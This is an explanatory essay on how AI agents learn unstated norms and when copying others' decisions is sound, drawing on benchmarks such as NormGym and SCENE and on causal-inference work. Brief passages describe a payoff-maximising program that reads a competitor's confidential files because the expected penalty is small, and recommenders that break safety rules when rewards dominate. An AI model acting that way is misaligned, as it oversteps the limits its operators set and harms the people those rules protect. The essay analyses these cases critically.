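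In a simulation of ten agents running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, every agent had adopted a norm against smoking in a café and was following it by the end of the second simulated day, in all five runs. Three of the agents started with norms and tried to spread them. Carlos, one of the other seven, liked to smoke anywhere. At 9:00 on the first morning, another agent told him about the harm smoking does. He apologised and put out his cigarette, but he was smoking in the café again 12 minutes later. One of the three agents that started with norms then told him that the café prohibited smoking, and by 9:17 the norm was in his database. The next day he reminded another agent of it.

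Carlos had little to infer, because two agents had verbally objected to his smoking and GPT-4's training text already covered smoking bans. When 30 human judges rated the agents' reasoning on a seven-point scale, they gave planning 6.4 but learning from observation only 5.1. Because of the conflict check, an agent that arrived with the norm "always tip" would reject a local norm against tipping.

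Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Modules*, studied how a newcomer learns whose announcements a community follows. In their simulated village, one or more chieftains keep telling everyone which of five fruits to harvest, and the villagers follow one chieftain or none. Before acting, the newcomer (a GPT-4 agent) predicts whether the community would criticise an action and whether each chieftain would. Each time a chieftain's judgement differs from the community's, the newcomer reduces the weight it gives that chieftain. If each difference halves the weight, a chieftain who has differed three times counts for an eighth as much as one who has never differed.

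With this module, the newcomer picked the right fruit at least 90% of the time, while the same model without it often failed to settle on that fruit. When the village had a single chieftain whom everyone ignored, the newcomer learned to ignore the chieftain too if five villagers could criticise it, but not if only one could. Sarkar and colleagues ran each setting only three times. The villagers' criticism also stated the rule, as in "you know that in this community we are supposed to harvest berries". Neither study therefore shows whether a language model can find a rule that nobody states.

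### Fifty hidden norms

Li and colleagues built NormGym to test exactly that. The newcomer moves around a grid that represents a café, which it shares with several other agents in orange, green or blue shirts. It has to reach a target, such as the counter or a chair, and then leave. One of 50 arbitrary norms, all invented for the test, is in force:

| Family | Norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave through the left door |
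| Procedure | 11 | Nobody may move on two turns in a row |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue at the counter must form a zigzag |
| Allocation | 11 | Orange agents leave by the left door, green by the bottom door, blue by the right |

The environment doesn't block violations, but a red cross visible to everyone marks the violator for one step. Reaching a goal earns 10 points and a violation loses 20, so one violation cancels out the points for the whole task. The models' instructions state that a norm may apply and explain what the red cross means.

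The learning phase lasts 200 steps. At each step the newcomer receives a picture of the café and a list of positions, chooses a move, and writes down its current guess about the norm. At least one of the other agents ignores the norm, so there are always violations to see. Li and colleagues then freeze the guess and test the newcomer in three new episodes in the café and three in a new layout, such as a library or a bank. They place the entrances and goals so that the shortest route always breaks the norm. An episode counts as a success only if the newcomer reaches both goals without a violation.

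These are the success rates in percent. All columns except the last are for the café:

| Newcomer | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms | All norms, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |
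| Best human result for each norm | 100 | 100 | 88 | 67 | 88 | 88 |

Four smaller open-weight models did far worse. Ministral-3-8B succeeded in 3.3% of the café episodes and Qwen3-VL-8B in 1.3%, while Llama-3.2-11B and GLM-4.6V-Flash never succeeded. The study does not cover the newer models that Anthropic and OpenAI have since released.

The main difficulty was finding the norm. GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled its success rate when it was told the norm, and Claude Opus 5 scored 95.7% on reaching its goals when violations were ignored. Both models scored only a few points lower in a new layout, so they had mostly learned a rule rather than a specific route.

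The human row shows that people can learn these norms, but not how well a typical person does. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, so about four people attempted each norm. Li and colleagues report only the best result, an advantage the models did not have. An average person may have done much worse than 88%.

Li and colleagues also trained reinforcement learners from scratch, for a million steps per norm. The learners succeeded in 8.0% or 12.7% of the café episodes, depending on the type of neural network. They had mainly learned from the penalties for violations and collisions that it was safer not to move, and in about a fifth of the episodes they only waited. Without those penalties, the same learners reached nearly all of their goals but broke the norm most of the time.

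### Whose violations do the models learn from?

Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol grade each guess against the true norm at every step. Human raters agreed with about 70% of the grades in a sample. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then stalled, even though the models kept breaking the norm and receiving red crosses.

The models' guesses about the rules improved most after their own violations, less after another agent's violations, and hardly at all after other agents complied. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol decided at around step 40 that agents could not move within six squares of an agent from another colour group. Over the next 56 steps, the other agents made 173 such moves. None drew a red cross, the sanction NormGym gives for every violation, so any one of these moves was enough to refute the guess. The model dropped the guess only at step 96, when it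 received a red cross itself.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* defines a sanction as socially caused information that makes an observer less likely to take an action that would otherwise have been the likelier choice. By this definition, a red cross on another agent was barely a sanction for these models.

How the models received their evidence may explain part of the gap. Their written memory listed everyone's positions over the last ten steps, any red crosses the newcomer itself had received in those steps, and up to five of its older violations. Another agent's red cross appeared only in the picture for that step, so it was gone by the next step unless the model had mentioned it in its reasoning. Recording everyone's red crosses in memory might have narrowed the gap, but it would have done less about the 173 ignored moves, because the memory already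 listed where the other agents had been. Human participants mostly reported relying on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

The models' final guesses also included many rules that were not part of the norm. Of the rules Claude Opus 5 wrote, 43% were spurious and another 29% repeated the task instructions. For a norm about how the queue should bend, it described the queue correctly but added a required route to the exit and several areas to avoid. Claude Opus 5 still had the highest success rate, so many of these additions must have been harmless, like some of the extra rules that Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer adopted in the orchard.

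Training on other norms helped a little. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The best results came from training it both to choose compliant moves and to judge whether another agent's move broke the norm. Its success rate in the café rose from zero to 13.7% (7 of 51 episodes). On prepared examples with unfamiliar norms, it judged other agents' moves correctly 83.6% of the time, up from 53.4% before training. But in the café, it still hardly revised its guess after watching others. They trained only this model, so a larger one might gain more from the same training.

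### Silence as a sanction

In *Reading the Room*, the only sanction is a refusal to talk, unlike a red cross, which shows who did something wrong and when. A newcomer, Gemma-3 4B, joins two GPT-5 Nano agents that are discussing difficult multiple-choice questions. Each agent answers, reads the others' reasoning, and revises its answer over three rounds. The two established agents follow one of 48 hidden norms, such as including the symbol ±, beginning with the made-up word "zorbax", writing "drendal" instead of "and", or using the word "true" exactly twice. If the newcomer's latest message breaks the norm, the others reply "No response." and withhold their reasoning. The newcomer then gets fewer answers right, because it does better when it can read the others' reasoning. Over 50 questions, it mostly watches at first and gradually takes part more.

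The newcomer did not learn the norms from a record of the last ten discussions alone, even when the researchers ran it on a Claude Sonnet model. It was also at a disadvantage compared with the models in NormGym, because the researchers warned it that others might avoid discussion but did not tell it that a norm might be the reason.

The researchers then added a normative module, a second model that knows there are patterns or norms to follow and edits the newcomer's message before it goes out. They tried four designs:

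- **Direct Edit** rewrites the message to match transcripts of earlier discussions, without stating any rule.
- **Infer + Edit** first sums up the norm in a sentence or two, then edits the message to fit.
- **Theory of Mind** keeps a written record of its own guess and what it is still unsure about. It infers what each established agent takes the norm to be and how actively that agent enforces it, then revises its guess.
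- **Contrastive** compares the established agents' messages with the newcomer messages that they refused to answer, and looks for the difference.

Direct Edit, the simplest design, did best. Its messages followed the norm 61% of the time on average. Infer + Edit's rate depended heavily on the model inside the module. It was 63% with Gemma 4 31B, 12% with GPT-5 Nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B. A weak model that summarizes the norm wrongly will then edit every message to fit the wrong rule.

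The modules did much better on norms that required one symbol, emoji or fixed phrase (61%) than on those that required using a word an exact number of times (17%). Some differences in performance are hard to explain from the rules themselves. With Direct Edit, Qwen3 8B followed a norm of beginning its messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time, but followed the same kind of norm for "zorbax" less than 2% of the time.

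A low score here can mean that the module did not find the norm or that it could not follow it. Counting words, for example, is hard for small models even when they know what to count. NormGym separates these causes by telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm. The prompts in *Reading the Room* may also have caused some failures. The editing prompt for the Contrastive module asks for plain text with no special characters, yet a third of the norms require a symbol or an emoji, which may be one reason the module scored zero on many norms.

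### Copying habits that nobody enforces

In another experiment, the established agents also had individual habits, such as adding a star to messages or using the word "velmish". They never refused to talk to a newcomer that lacked these habits. A newcomer with normative competence would adopt the norm and ignore the habits.

The modules did not distinguish the norm from habits. Modules that followed the norm better also copied more habits, and many copied habits more often than they followed the norm. Theory of Mind and Contrastive, which take refusals into account, copied somewhat less. When the norm was to include a lightning bolt, a Theory of Mind module identified it but also added the star and the words "side" and "velmish" to its rule.

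Psychologists call copying unnecessary actions over-imitation, and children do it too. It may be reasonable, since adding "velmish" takes one word, while leaving out something that turns out to be the norm means another round of discussion for the newcomer. According to *Reading the Room*, children copy pointless actions because they take them to be norms, and copy less when there is another explanation or when copying has a drawback. It cites a 2016 experiment by Stefanie Keupp and colleagues in which preschoolers considered material costs and copied selectively.

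The researchers therefore gave copying a drawback. They limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave the established agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet, writing an alliterative sentence for every letter of the alphabet, or setting out the reasoning in at least twelve numbered steps. A newcomer that copied the sonnet would have little room left for its answer. Both the newcomer and its module were told about the limit.

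Nearly every combination of module and model then did much worse, both at following the norm and at answering the questions. Gemma 4 31B, previously the best model, lost more than half of its performance on both measures with every module. The researchers conclude that the models kept copying regardless of the drawbacks. The largest drops occurred in those that had copied most before, which supports this conclusion. However, the new habits also changed the transcripts the modules had to learn from, and a lightning bolt is harder to notice in a transcript that also contains sonnets. Keeping the sonnets but lifting the word limit would show how much of the drop came from this change. The comparison with children is also indirect, since no children or adults took part in the debates.

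### Why did a habit mislead some models and not others?

NormGym seems to give a different answer. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly in every test and gave all the other agents an extra habit, either leaving by the same door or pausing after every step. No agent received a red cross for ignoring the habit. GPT-5.6 Sol still succeeded every time on six of the norms but did worse on the other two, which each banned a particular door. In one of these, it took the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way, and missed the ban.

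The two studies conflict less than they appear to because they count different things as errors. *Reading the Room* counts a copied habit as an error even if the newcomer also follows the norm. NormGym's success rate counts only violations and unfinished tasks, so a newcomer that needlessly paused after every step could still score 100%. Claude Opus 5's spurious rules suggest that strong models also pick up irrelevant patterns, at least in the rules they write down. The eight norms were the easiest for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the result may not hold for the other 42.

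The choice of models may explain some of the remaining difference. The module results in *Reading the Room* come from GPT-5 Nano, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 31B, and models about the size of the smaller two failed almost completely in NormGym. Yet within *Reading the Room*, the more capable models copied more. The researchers did not run GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5 in the debates, so it is unknown whether that trend reverses in the strongest models.

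Better evidence suggests that the clarity of the sanction matters. A red cross marks one move at one moment, but a refusal applies to a whole message, so the newcomer has to work out which feature was wrong or missing. Most of the debate norms also require an action rather than forbid one, so the refusal follows an omission. The rule miner in the simulated restaurant also had difficulty with an omission, when customers left no tip.

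In *SCENE*, Jacniacki and Bilski (2026) compared kinds of sanction. They placed language models in simulated group chats whose other members followed a norm, without telling the models that there was one. In one chat, students respond to bad exam results with dark jokes, and a newcomer that offers sympathy breaks the norm. Each of six models took part in 1,000 chats. After a sanction, Claude Opus 4.7 backed down within three turns 84.3% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 79.7%. The other four, all open-weight, ranged from 57.6% (Mistral Medium 3.1) to 71.9% (Gemma 3-27B). Across all six, models backed down after 80.4% of direct callouts but only 61.4% of mocking imitations. An apology counts as backing down, though, so a model can score well without understanding what it did wrong.

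SCENE also provides some evidence that strong models learn from what others do. For Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the more examples of the norm they had seen before their first violation, the fewer violations they committed afterwards (correlations of −0.33 and −0.24). This looks like the learning from compliant behaviour that was almost absent in NormGym, but confounding could produce the same correlations without any learning. If a norm happens to suit a model's usual manner, the first violation will come late, after many examples, and later violations will be rare. The open-weight models showed no such correlation, which counts somewhat against this explanation, since norms that suited their usual manner should have produced one for them too.

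The tasks also differ. In a debate, a language model can reproduce a habit by writing one more word, with almost no penalty. In the café, the newcomer loses a fraction of a point with every pause and reaches the goal later, so it has its own reason not to copy the habit. The debates that penalized copying suggest that a penalty alone does not make small models selective, but they don't show whether it would make GPT-5.6 Sol selective.

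A model may already have habits that match or conflict with a real norm, a complication that arbitrary norms are designed to avoid. In SCENE, models complied 99% of the time when the group used first names or other informal address, but only 64% of the time when it used formal address. They also complied more often with norms that called for long answers than with those that called for short ones. A program might therefore do worse than its NormGym score suggests in an office that writes curt messages, and better in a chatty one.

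A workplace agent would also have harder tasks than walking to a counter. *The Agent's First Day* (2026) tested models as trainees in 50 simulated workplace scenarios that had no hidden norms, and the best model, Gemini-3-Flash, succeeded in 35% of them. An agent that struggles with its main task may be less able to track how colleagues react.

The simplest remedy for the scheduling program in London may be to ask what the norm is. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 44.0% to 90.7% once it knew the norm, a far larger gain than training has produced so far. These tests reveal little about how well models would learn norms by asking, because the newcomer in NormGym can only move or wait, and the agents in the debates ignore any message that breaks their norm, even a question about it.

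## When does a good outcome show that a decision is worth copying?

The scheduling program in London can ask colleagues about rules that they can state, but for most other decisions it has only its records. Priya booked a call with Tokyo for 8 a.m. and the client signed, which gives the program some reason to book the next Tokyo call for 8 a.m. too. But the success may have been luck. Priya may save early calls for clients who are already keen, or may mention only the calls that went well. Nobody knows whether the client would also have signed at 9 a.m., and Priya may have skills or aims that the program doesn't share. Any of these can make a poor decision look worth copying, even if everyone in the office is honest.

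### Luck and missing failures

Suppose 20 colleagues each use a different method to persuade clients, none of the methods makes any difference, and clients agree half the time. After three attempts each, the chance that at least one colleague has a perfect record is 1 − (7/8)²⁰, or 93%. A newcomer that copies whoever has the best results (success-biased copying) would conclude that this colleague's method always works. After ten attempts each, the chance that anyone has a perfect record falls to 2%, but somebody will still have the best record by luck.

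A longer record doesn't help if people leave out their failures. If an action succeeds with probability *p*, and people report only a share *r* of its failures, its apparent success rate is

*p* / (*p* + *r*(1 − *p*))

If people report every success but only one failure in five, a shortcut that works half the time will look 83% successful. Suppose the office also has an official procedure that works 70% of the time, and staff must report every failure. The shortcut will look better than the procedure, although it is worse. The program can't detect this from the reports alone. It would need a separate count of all attempts, for example from the calendar.

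### A comparison that comes out backwards

Now suppose that the records are complete. The office needs clients to approve contracts, and staff can either phone the client (action A) or send an email (action B). Some cases are easy, such as routine renewals, and others are hard, such as disputed invoices. The invented results are:

| | A: phone | B: email |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 19 of 20 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
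| Hard cases | 48 of 80 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| All cases | 67 of 100 (67%) | 82 of 100 (82%) |

Email looks better overall, but phoning works better for both easy and hard cases, a pattern statisticians call Simpson's paradox. It happens here because staff mostly phone about the hard cases. Difficulty confounds the comparison because it affects both the choice of action and the outcome, which makes phoning look worse than it is.

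The program can remove the effect of difficulty by comparing the two actions within each kind of case and then averaging over the mix of cases it expects. If half the cases are easy and half are hard, phoning succeeds in (95 + 60)/2 = 77.5% of them and emailing in (90 + 50)/2 = 70%.

Inverse-propensity weighting gives the same answer and is easier to use when there are many kinds of case. It divides each outcome by the probability that the observed person would choose that action in that context. For *n* cases in total, the estimated success rate of action *a* is

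V(*a*) = (1/*n*) × Σ *yᵢ* / p(*a* | *xᵢ*)

where the sum runs over the cases in which someone chose *a*, *yᵢ* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and *xᵢ* is the context. Staff phoned about 20 of the 100 easy cases and 80 of the 100 hard ones, so the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. Each success by phone in an easy case therefore counts five times, because it stands in for the easy cases that staff handled by email. The estimates are

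phone: (19/0.2 + 48/0.8) / 200 = (95 + 60)/200 = 77.5%

email: (72/0.8 + 10/0.2) / 200 = (90 + 50)/200 = 70%

The method fails if nobody recorded which cases were hard. The program would then have only the overall rate at which staff phoned, which is half, so it would divide everything by 0.5 and produce the same misleading 67% and 82%. The method also fails if staff never tried one of the actions in some kind of case. If they had never emailed about a hard case, the formula would give email (72/0.8)/200 = 45%, as if every such email would have failed. Rare choices are nearly as bad. If staff had emailed about only one hard case in a hundred, the outcome of that case would count a hundred times.

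Correcting for confounding doesn't remove luck either. Few easy cases were handled by phone and few hard ones by email, so phoning's corrected lead of 7.5 points has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 7 points. The two methods could well be equally good. Email's misleading 15-point lead before the correction has a standard error of only 6 points, so it would pass the usual test of statistical significance, while phoning's lead would not.

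### Mistaking an effect for a cause

A learner can make a similar mistake by copying an expert's choices without looking at outcomes. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a robot learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl. It will then succeed in every demonstrated situation but may fail if somebody moves the bowl.

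Researchers call this causal confusion, after *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). The paper's example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. An imitator that can see the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on, because the light predicts braking very well. On the road, it fails to brake for a pedestrian because the light is still off. An imitator that can't see the dashboard has to learn to brake for the pedestrian instead, and drives better.

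To test this, de Haan and colleagues trained imitators on five standard control tasks, including the video game Pong. The imitators had the same neural networks and demonstrations, but only some also saw the expert's previous action. All of them could predict the expert's choices in new demonstrations almost perfectly. But when they had to act for themselves, the imitators that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, they played worse even though they predicted the expert's choices better.

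The same pattern had appeared in a 2019 simulated driving study that de Haan and colleagues cite. Imitators given the car's past path predicted the expert's actions better than those without it, but they drove only about half as far and had almost twice as many collisions. A developer who compares programs only by how well they predict held-back records could therefore choose the worse one.

To remedy this, de Haan and colleagues propose experimenting. If a situation has *n* features, any of the 2ⁿ subsets might contain the true causes of the expert's choices. They trained one network that could act on any subset, let it try some of them, and favoured the features that led to higher total rewards. On the two simplest tasks, this identified the right features within tens of attempts. It also helped in all three video games, and in two of them it fully made up for the harm from the extra information.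 Asking the expert what to do in situations where different subsets led to different actions also worked on the simple tasks, but not in the video games.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that the researchers had planted the misleading feature themselves. It deals with imitators that learn to repeat the expert's last action, and its remedy needs no experiments, but only because it assumes that the last action is what misleads the learner. *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses records of where people looked to show the learner which features matter. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each form of the problem has so far needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one form works on another. The general alternative is to keep asking the expert during training, which is expensive.

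### When the expert knows something the learner doesn't

A learner can also lack information that the people it imitates used. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022; first presented in 2020), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, consider a program that learns to drive from drone recordings of a motorway. The recordings show the position and speed of every car, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the human drivers use.

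In the simplest version, every variable is 0 or 1. The right action depends on both the traffic and the tail light, and the human driver always chooses it and scores 1. From above, the tail light is as unpredictable as a coin toss. A program that copies how often drivers accelerate in each traffic situation scores 0.5 on average. Any other program that uses only the traffic gets the same average, so more recordings of perfect driving would not help.

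Zhang and colleagues worked out when copying is certain to succeed. Draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, then erase the arrows that lead out of the action X. Copying works if the learner can observe some set of features Z that blocks every remaining connection between X and the outcome Y, which they write as

(Y ⊥ X | Z)

The learner should then choose each action as often as the expert did in the same circumstances, so that π(x | z) = P(x | z). In the motorway example, no such set exists, because the tail light affects both what the driver does and how well it turns out.

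Adding features to Z can break the condition as well as satisfy it. In one experiment, the learner could also see whether a car in the left lane was braking. That car might brake because of the tail light or because of bad weather. The weather didn't affect the expert's speed, but it would affect the speed of a learner that copied how the expert drove whenever the other car braked. When the learner ignored the other car, the distribution of its rewards almost exactly matched the expert's, with a distance of 0.0018 between them. The distance was 0.2937 when the learner used everything it could see.

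Copying can succeed even when no suitable set of features exists. If the action affects the outcome only through an intermediate result the learner can observe, the learner may be able to choose actions that produce that result as often as the expert's did. In a test with images of handwritten digits, this method came closer to the expert's results than plain copying did (a distance of 0.06 instead of 0.19).

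All of this requires a correct causal diagram, which somebody in an office would have to draw. The program can see the calendar, but not conversations in person. If Lee books Friday meetings only after asking everyone in person, the calendar will show that Lee's Friday meetings go well, and a program that copies them without asking will annoy people. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) extends the approach to cases with a further disturbance that neither the expert nor the learner can see. The method uses earlier parts of the recording to separate the disturbance's influence from the expert's real reasons.

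### Outcomes that nobody can see

A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases the defendant beforehand. Past decisions therefore determine which cases have a known outcome, a difficulty that *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) named. Comparing similar defendants only partly solves it, because the judge may have reacted to something missing from the file, such as how the defendant behaved in court.

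Such records also favour harsh decisions. A judge who jails everyone has no visible failures, so a program that copied the judge with the fewest known mistakes would learn to jail everyone. A bank that refuses a loan likewise has no visible failure. An article from the Minneapolis Fed, *Who Decides? How Algorithms and Humans Interact in Judges' Decisions about Bail*, suggests that this imbalance may push human decision-makers towards harshness too.

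*The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a method called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose two judges each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 12 fail to return to court. A program then picks the ten it would have jailed from the lenient judge's 90. That leaves 80, as many as the strict judge released, and the court knows whether each of them returned. If only eight failed to return, the program chose better than the strict judge.

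Contraction works only if the judges get similar mixes of cases, as they do when courts assign cases more or less at random. Because it can only make a lenient judge's decisions stricter, it can't show what would happen if the program released someone whom even the most lenient judge would have jailed.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used such near-random assignment, along with other methods, to compare judges with an algorithm that predicted defendants' behaviour. In one simulation, decisions based on the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities. These are upper figures from a simulation, not results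 from a court that used the algorithm, but they are strong evidence that a program should not simply copy the average judge.

The problem is still central to comparisons of this kind. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes new statistical methods for it, which their developers demonstrated in a real criminal-justice setting. The scheduling program's records have a gap on Friday afternoons. If almost nobody meets then, the calendar can't show how well such meetings would go, and the program could find out only by trying one or asking people.

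### Someone else's goals and abilities

Kleinberg and colleagues also raise the possibility that judges care about more than the algorithm predicts, such as violent crime in particular or racial inequity. A decision that looks like a mistake by one measure may be right given what the judge cares about. A decision can also be right for the person who made it but wrong for an observer to copy.

To decide whether to take action *a* in context *x*, a learner would ideally calculate

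value(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*, *x*, learner) × U(*o*)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P is the probability of each outcome if the learner itself acts, and U is how much that outcome is worth to the learner. The records show how often each outcome followed when somebody else acted, and perhaps how pleased that person was.

Suppose that offering a discount raises the share of clients who sign from 60% to 80%, and that Tom earns a bonus for every signature, so the discount is good for him. If the discount cuts the profit on each sale by a third, the company earns an average of 0.8 × 2/3 = 53% of the full-price profit per client with the discount, compared with 60% without it. A program that works for the company should not copy Tom, even though he gets more signatures.

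Differences in ability change how likely a decision is to succeed. If Priya's early calls succeed because of a ten-year relationship with the client, the same call from a newcomer may fail. Correcting for the client and the time of day doesn't remove this difference, because it comes from who makes the call. If the office has had other newcomers, their results would be better evidence.

### Agents that learn from their own past cases

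Many language-model agents now keep records of their own work and consult them when a similar task comes up. Bad records can do a lot of damage even here, though this should be the easiest case of learning from records because an agent has roughly the same goals and abilities as it had last week.

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents that ran mainly on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. One answered questions about hospital records, one planned routes for a car, and one identified attacks on a network. For each new task, the agent retrieved between one and four similar past cases and used them as examples. The more a new task resembled a past one, the more the agent's answer resembled the past answer, whether or not that answer had been right. If the agent copied a wrong answer and stored the result, it passed the error on to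 later tasks.

The researchers compared several rules for what to store. These are the success rates in percent:

| New cases that the agent stores | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| All | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Those a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Those that match the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Agents that stored every case did worse than agents with a fixed memory, which stored nothing new. Filtering cases by outcome helped a great deal when the filter was accurate, but the accurate filter compared each case with a known correct answer, which an office seldom has. When the filter relied on a language model's judgements instead, agents did much better with hospital records but drove worse than they did with a fixed memory.

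Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting stored cases if the tasks that used them tended to go badly. With the accurate filter, deletion raised success on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7%. With the language model as judge, deletion lowered success from 60.7% to 53.1%, because the model sometimes misjudged good cases, which the agent then deleted.

An agent can also store general rules drawn from its cases, such as "check the drawers first". Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, argue that this makes errors harder to remove. Suppose an agent stores a faulty rule, follows it, and records what it did. Even if someone deletes the rule, the agent may later read those records and draw the same rule again.

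Wang and colleagues tested agents built on three open-weight models in text-based simulations of household tasks, online shopping and elementary science. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks before a final test on new ones. On average, agents that stored only their raw cases succeeded in 53.5% of the final tasks, compared with 49.0% for those that stored only rules and 49.3% for those that stored both. A design they call Anti-Persistence did best, at 59.9%. It keeps the raw cases, including failures. When past results on similar tasks suggest that advice will help, it writes new advice for the current task and then discards it.

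A more direct comparison changed only that last step. When the Llama-4-Scout model kept its advice for later use instead of discarding it, its success on household tasks fell from 54.7% to 26.7%. Qwen3-Coder-Next, which was much better at these tasks, lost only about three points. Keeping the advice also made both models worse at shopping tasks.

The evidence that faulty rules lead to new ones is weaker. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as faulty if tasks that used it succeeded less often than tasks that did not. In most of the six settings they checked, rules that came from cases influenced by a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged too. But they acknowledge that an agent may retrieve some rules mainly for difficult tasks, which would make those rules look faulty for the same reason that phoning looked worse than email. In a separate test on 30 tasks, the researchers supplied the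 rules themselves. Correct rules raised the success rate from 23% to 40%, while incorrect rules lowered it to 20%, or about one fewer successful task.

Screening the rules had mixed results. When GPT-5.5 checked each new rule before the agent stored it, success at shopping rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding screened rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%. A rule can be correct for the case it came from but bad advice for the next, which may be why it helps to keep the cases and reconsider the rules each time.

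### Why payoffs miss prohibitions

An action can work well and still be forbidden, so a correct estimate of how well it works doesn't show whether it is allowed. Suppose reading a competitor's confidential files gains 1 each time, and the office catches one offender in 50 and imposes a penalty of 20. The average payoff is 1 − 20/50 = 0.6, so a program that maximises payoffs will read the files. Its estimate is perfect, but it treats the penalty only as a reduction in payoff, not as a sign that reading the files is forbidden. Like the rule miner in the simulated restaurant, it also has no penalties to learn from if everyone else obeys the rule.

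Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems*, had a program learn prohibitions and rewards from different sources. Their main example is a film service whose users include children. A child might give a violent film a high rating, so the program won't learn from ratings alone to withhold it from children.

In the first phase, the program proposes matches between films and users, and a teacher tells it whether each is allowed. In the second phase, the teacher is gone and the program sees only ratings. It gives each option the score

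σ × (estimated reward) + (1 − σ) × (estimated acceptability)

and picks the option with the highest score. The estimates are random draws from the program's current beliefs, so it sometimes tries options it is unsure about. The designer sets σ. At 0 the program follows only what the teacher taught it, and at 1 it follows only the ratings.

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this with real film ratings, but they made up the users' ages and the rules about which genres suited which age group. After 100,000 randomly chosen examples from the teacher, the program made 50,000 recommendations. Regret is the average reward it lost by not choosing the option with the highest reward:

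| Program | Regret | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Given the rules outright | 0.229 | 0 |
| σ = 0 | 0.277 | 0 |
| σ = 0.25 | 0.222 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.193 | 212 |
| σ = 0.75 | 0.181 | 2,417 |
| σ = 1 | about 0.18 | 27,654 |

The program that followed only the ratings broke the rules in more than half of its recommendations. With σ at 0.25, the program broke no rules and earned about as much as one that knew the rules from the start. Raising σ from 0.75 to 1 gained almost nothing and multiplied the violations by 11.

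The choice of examples also mattered. When the program picked its own examples in the first phase instead of getting random ones, it still made 489 violations with σ at 0, which Balakrishnan and colleagues found surprising. One possible reason is that the program mostly proposed matches it already believed acceptable, so it saw too few forbidden ones, much as courts don't see how the defendants they jail would have behaved if released.

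A weighted score also can't make a prohibition absolute. Suppose a forbidden film has an estimated reward of 0.9 and an acceptability of 0.3, and a permitted one has 0.4 and 0.9. With σ at 0.5, the permitted film scores higher, 0.65 to 0.60, but with σ at 0.75, the forbidden one does, 0.75 to 0.53. In a second test, the program chose doses of the blood thinner warfarin, and the researchers added a rule against giving it to patients with a certain combination of features. The program earned rewards for matching the correct dose, so it gave up a reward every time it obeyed the rule. Even with σ at 0.25, it broke the rule about 1,500 times in 20,000 decisions.

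When a rule protects patients, a designer would do better to remove the forbidden options before comparing payoffs, as the program given the rules did. A learner with only examples would then need to detect when it is too uncertain to decide. Balakrishnan and colleagues plan to let the program consult someone who knows the rules during the second phase, which would help most with cases its examples never covered.

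## Which other agents should a learner trust?

A program has to work out who knows the rules before it can consult them. The staff of the London office may give it conflicting advice and examples, and some of its records may come from people or programs it has never dealt with. It also has to decide when to copy others and when to find out for itself. Biologists and anthropologists have modelled these choices since the 1980s, originally to explain why animals and people copy one another. Researchers have recently extended the models to groups that include AI systems.

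### Copying the successful or copying the majority

Success-biased copying favours people with better outcomes. In a simple version, the probability of copying person *j* is

P(copy *j*) = π*ⱼ* / Σ π*ₖ*

where π*ⱼ* is that person's payoff and the sum runs over everyone the learner can observe. If Priya's method earns 20, Tom's 10 and Lee's 10, the program copies Priya half of the time. A stricter version always copies the person with the highest payoff.

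Conformist copying ignores outcomes. For two options, A and B, *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* gives the formula

P(A) = *x*ᶠ / (*x*ᶠ + (1 − *x*)ᶠ)
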